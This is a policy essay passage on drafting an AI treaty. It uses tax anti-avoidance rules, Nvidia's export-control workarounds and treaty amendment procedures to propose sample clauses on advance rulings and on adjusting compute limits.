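Critics object that people can't plan if officials decide afterwards what a rule means. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine*, written about an earlier version of the American test, says that detailed tax rules let people calculate what they owe with reasonable accuracy, but that courts can deny a benefit even to someone who satisfies those rules. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, argued in a court brief that judges must state clearly when the doctrine is relevant, because taxpayers are entitled to fair notice. In 2004 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the country's first general rule against tax avoidance, and Poland had no new one until 2016.

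The objection is serious for AI. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run before learning that a regulator disagrees with its reading of the rule. Officials could also use a vague rule against companies they dislike.

Precise rules alone don't protect honest developers much either, if a competitor can avoid them by setting up a second company. The double reasonableness test also gives developers the benefit of the doubt. It would be too lenient for deciding whether a system needs examining, since experts can reasonably disagree about a dangerous system. It is better suited to deciding penalties, because a developer that made a defensible choice should have to correct it but not be punished for it.

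**Advance rulings.** A tax authority can tell a taxpayer in advance how it will treat a transaction. Britain's general anti-abuse rule has no ruling system of its own. But if HMRC has approved a transaction under another provision and the taxpayer disclosed everything relevant, HMRC can't use the general rule to withdraw that approval. An advance ruling would be more useful to an AI developer than to most taxpayers, because a large training run is expensive to repeat.

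Rulings have drawbacks too. A developer can ask about a series of slightly different plans to find exactly where the boundary lies. A government can also use rulings to favour its own companies. In 2014 leaked documents showed that Luxembourg had approved hundreds of arrangements that greatly reduced multinational companies' taxes. Other parties to an AI treaty should therefore see every ruling and be able to challenge it.

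**Published examples.** HMRC publishes the advisory panel's opinions without naming the taxpayers. In August 2026, for example, it released the *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026), in which the panel found that a scheme that used dual payments to disguise pay was not a reasonable course of action, so anyone selling a similar scheme now has little excuse. Examples help less when technology changes quickly, and developers will say that their own case is different. The regulator should therefore publish its reasons along with the result, so that developers can apply them to new designs.

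Three new paragraphs of Annex E put these replies into the sample clause:

> **Annex E**
>
> 6. **A developer intended to evade this Treaty if a step it took avoided a requirement and nobody could reasonably think that the step had a sufficient technical or commercial reason.**
>
> 7. **A developer may ask the licensing authority whether planned work would circumvent this Treaty. The authority must answer within 30 days. A developer that disclosed every relevant fact and followed its plan may rely on the answer and faces no penalty. If tests later show that a system needs a licence, the developer must still stop using it until it has one.**
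>
> 8. **The authority sends each answer to the other Parties and publishes its reasons without trade secrets. Any Party may refer an answer to the panel under Annex F. The panel's ruling applies to future work.**

Under paragraph 7, the developer with two companies could have described its product to the authority before training either model. The authority would probably have told it to apply for a licence, and the developer would have lost a month instead of two training runs. If many developers ask about linked models, the Parties should write a rule for such models into Annex A instead of continuing to decide case by case.

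## Amending technical limits quickly

The Parties can't yet write a rule for linked models into Annex A, because the sample clause has no procedure for changing an annex or the limit of 10^25 operations. Negotiating an amendment and waiting for every government to ratify it often takes years, while developers release new models every few months. The history of American export controls on AI chips illustrates how companies respond to a fixed technical limit and how long a regulator takes to correct it.

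### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
- It had a performance score (speed times bit length, as in the 2026 rule on remote access) of at least 4,800.

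Nvidia's A100 met both. It connected at 600 GB/s, and its score was 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second × 16 bits). Nvidia kept the processing speed, cut the connection speed to 400 GB/s and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. Euronews (2022) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, creating the H800.

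The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be restricted. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a manufacturer could have avoided the restriction by replacing an 800 mm² chip that scored 4,800 with three chips a third of the size that scored 1,600 each. The smaller chips would still have a density of 6, and the rule restricted chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

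BIS created a second tier for weaker data-centre chips. An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping them to China, and BIS had 25 days to object. This tier covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both tests, with a score of 2,368 and an area of about 814 mm², which gives a density of 2.9.

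| Chip | Public from | How it stayed outside the rule | Corrected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Connection of 400 GB/s; the limit was 600 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | Connection of 400 GB/s; the limit was 600 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | November 2023 | Score of 2,368 and density of 2.9; the limits were 2,400 and 3.2 | April 2025 | 17 months |

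Nvidia was right that the A800 complied with the rule. Whether it was circumvention depends on how much its slower connection mattered. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a slower connection can slow training. If the A800 had been much slower at training, it would have been the kind of weaker chip that the rule was meant to let China buy. BIS judged that the difference was small. The drafting mistake was to join the rule's two conditions with "and", because Nvidia could avoid the rule by designing a chip that failed to meet just one of them, and could choose the one its customers would notice least.

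The H20 is harder to call circumvention. Its score was about 15% of the H100's, so it was much weaker for training. But it had very fast memory, which helps to run finished models, and the 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed, according to the company's stock exchange filing (Nvidia, 2025). The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this had already happened at Tencent, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If so, the export was lawful but the use probably breached separate controls on supercomputers.

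BIS could make all of these corrections without a vote. It published the 2023 rule without first releasing a draft, and it restricted the H20 by informing the company. The delays of 7 to 17 months came before the decisions, while officials worked out whether a chip was a problem and what to do about it. A fixed date for reviewing each limit might have shortened those delays, but a fast voting procedure would not have.

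### Loosening the limits

The 2023 revision had a large effect at first. China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from up to a quarter to the middle single digits by February 2024, according to Fortune (2024). But a government that can tighten a limit quickly can also loosen it quickly. By August 2025 the Trump administration had approved sales of the H20 in exchange for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a fee of 25%.

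The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s, and presumes that it will refuse applications for stronger chips. An American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and a company may send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the score of the H20, whose export the government had stopped nine months earlier.

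China's own regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Two days later, BIS extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

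### How treaties change their lists

BIS can amend technical limits quickly because it acts for one government, whereas treaty parties have to agree on a change, or at least agree in advance on what happens when they disagree.

**Ozone.** The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds all of them. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. In 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

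**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to examine it. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

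The parties first changed the list of chemicals through this procedure after attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents that October, and Russia made its own proposal. After an objection, the conference adopted revised versions of both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. The delay did limited harm because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing the agents added duties to declare them and accept inspections. A general ban can therefore cover the gap while the parties update a list, as Annex E does for the sample clause.

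**Ships.** Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed the express acceptance of two thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. A technical amendment now takes effect on a set date unless a third of the parties, or parties that own half the world's merchant tonnage, object. A state that objects is not bound by the amendment.

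**Export lists.** Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Like the MTCR, it changes its lists only by consensus, and Russia belongs to both. In 2024 the United States and several allies adopted matching national controls on quantum computers because Wassenaar's members couldn't all agree on them.

| Procedure | Who decides | Vote | Usual time | Can a state opt out? |
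|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | All parties | Consensus, or two thirds with both majorities | Six months' notice, then about six more | No |
| Chemical weapons annex | Executive Council, then all parties | Silence; two thirds of the conference after an objection | Up to 14 months without an objection | No |
| Safety at sea | Maritime safety committee, then all parties | Two thirds, then silence | 18 months or more | Yes |
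| Wassenaar and MTCR lists | All members | Consensus | Reviewed about once a year | In practice, because the lists aren't legally binding |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Parliament or Council can block | Three to six months after the Commission acts | No |
| California's definitions | State legislature | Majority, and the governor's signature | About a year | Does not apply |

An opt-out makes sense for ships, since a state that keeps an old lifeboat standard mostly endangers its own crews. It would defeat a limit on AI training, because developers could move their largest training runs to the state that opted out.

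### Procedures for AI limits

The European Commission has the quickest procedure now in law for amending an AI limit. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when technical progress, such as better algorithms, makes that necessary. It does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a vote to pass the change. The Commission must consult national experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can revoke the power at any time.

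The Commission can't add a banned practice to Article 5 in this way. The ninth ban required a new regulation from the Parliament and the Council. As with the Montreal Protocol, changing a number is quicker than forbidding something new. That is sensible if the original list is broad enough.

California considered a similar power and dropped it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists removing this power among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

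The change was defensible because the Attorney General also enforces the law and would have decided whom to enforce it against. But a recommendation has no effect until legislators pass a bill, and most Californian statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. A proposal made in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, the threshold will by then be twice as lenient as when the department reviewed it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below the threshold.

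The MIRI-linked draft treaty goes furthest in the other direction. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* lets the new agency's Technical Secretariat modify the limits of 10^24 and 10^23 operations, under a procedure in another article. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* lets the same body redefine which research the treaty restricts. There is good reason to delegate these powers, since both the technology and the ways around the limits will change faster than governments can meet. But neither article restricts how far the secretariat can tighten or loosen the rules. This is risky in a treaty that presumes anyone above the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence and allows attacks on data centres as a last resort. If the secretariat lowered the limits, ordinary training could become evidence used to justify an attack.

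### Consent, overreach and instability

A parliament that ratified a limit of 10^25 operations may find its country bound by 10^24 without having voted on it. Supporters of fast amendment answer that the parliament agreed to the procedure, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. That answer is fair only if the parliament could see how far the procedure might move the limit, so the treaty should state the lowest and highest limits the procedure can set. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a limit that starts at 10^25 has to fall to 10^24 after a little over three years to keep covering that ability. If the treaty set a floor of 10^24, the Parties would then have to go back to their parliaments to lower the limit further.

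**Overreach.** Officials can use a power to amend for purposes other than the treaty's. The Congressional Research Service reports that former American officials accused the government of trading national security decisions for revenue. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Both examples concern looser controls, whereas critics of regulation usually fear tighter ones. A drafter can address both risks by requiring published evidence and later independent review for every change.

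Raising a limit should also be harder than lowering it, because a mistaken delay is easier to undo than a mistaken release. Under this rule, limits might only ever fall, so an emergency change should expire unless the Parties confirm it. Ordinary changes should not have an expiry date. If they did, one deadlocked meeting would restore the old, weaker limit.

Rule changes can be expensive for companies that complied with the old rules. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US export limits, then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments when the rule changed, according to Computer Weekly. Frequent changes can also leave companies unsure what the law is. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether an older licence requirement still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License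 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Companies therefore ask for consultation and long notice. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that Chinese buyers would have used a six-month delay in the first controls to stockpile. Developers could similarly start a dozen large training runs before a lower limit took effect. A better compromise is to protect only work that began before anyone knew of the change.

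A wider version of this objection is that regulators know too little to keep adjusting limits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a government that acts too early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed. That is a reason to make changes reversible and collect evidence between them, but not to keep the original limit, which negotiators chose with even less evidence.

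### An amendment procedure

The sample clause needs one more annex:

> **Annex G**
>
> 1. **Each Party appoints one expert to a technical committee. Every six months the committee reviews the limit in limb (a), the methods and percentages in Annex A and the reporting level in Annex D, and publishes its evidence.**
> 2. **The committee may propose a change to any of these by a two-thirds vote. The change binds every Party 60 days after publication unless more than a third of the Parties object. A change that loosens a control takes effect only if two thirds of the Parties vote for it.**
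> 3. **This procedure may not set the limit in limb (a) below a third of its level twelve months earlier, below 10^24 operations or above 10^25. Any change that this annex does not allow needs an amendment that the Parties ratify.**
> 4. **If a new product or method defeats a limit, the committee may put a change into effect at once, by the same vote and within the same bounds. The change expires after 120 days unless the Parties have accepted it under paragraph 2.**
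> 5. **A developer may finish a training run that it lawfully began before the committee published a change. If the run exceeds the new limit, nobody may use or release the model until the licensing authority has examined and licensed it.**
> 6. **Any Party may ask the panel under Annex F whether a change stays within these bounds and has support in the published evidence. The change remains in force until the panel rules.**

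The most powerful governments may reject paragraph 2 because it counts every Party equally. A concession modeled on the rule for ships would let Parties that together hold half of all declared AI chips block a change. But the United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing power, so it could veto any change by itself, and its own developers would be the first to ask it to do so.

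The committee could start with the analogue chips that Annex A does not count. The American rule of October 2022 already had a conversion rate for them, which treated each analogue operation as if it handled 8-bit numbers. If Annex A included a rate, the company that trained its model on such chips would have a single figure instead of a range. If that figure was below the limit, the company would no longer need a licence, even if other governments remained suspicious of the model.
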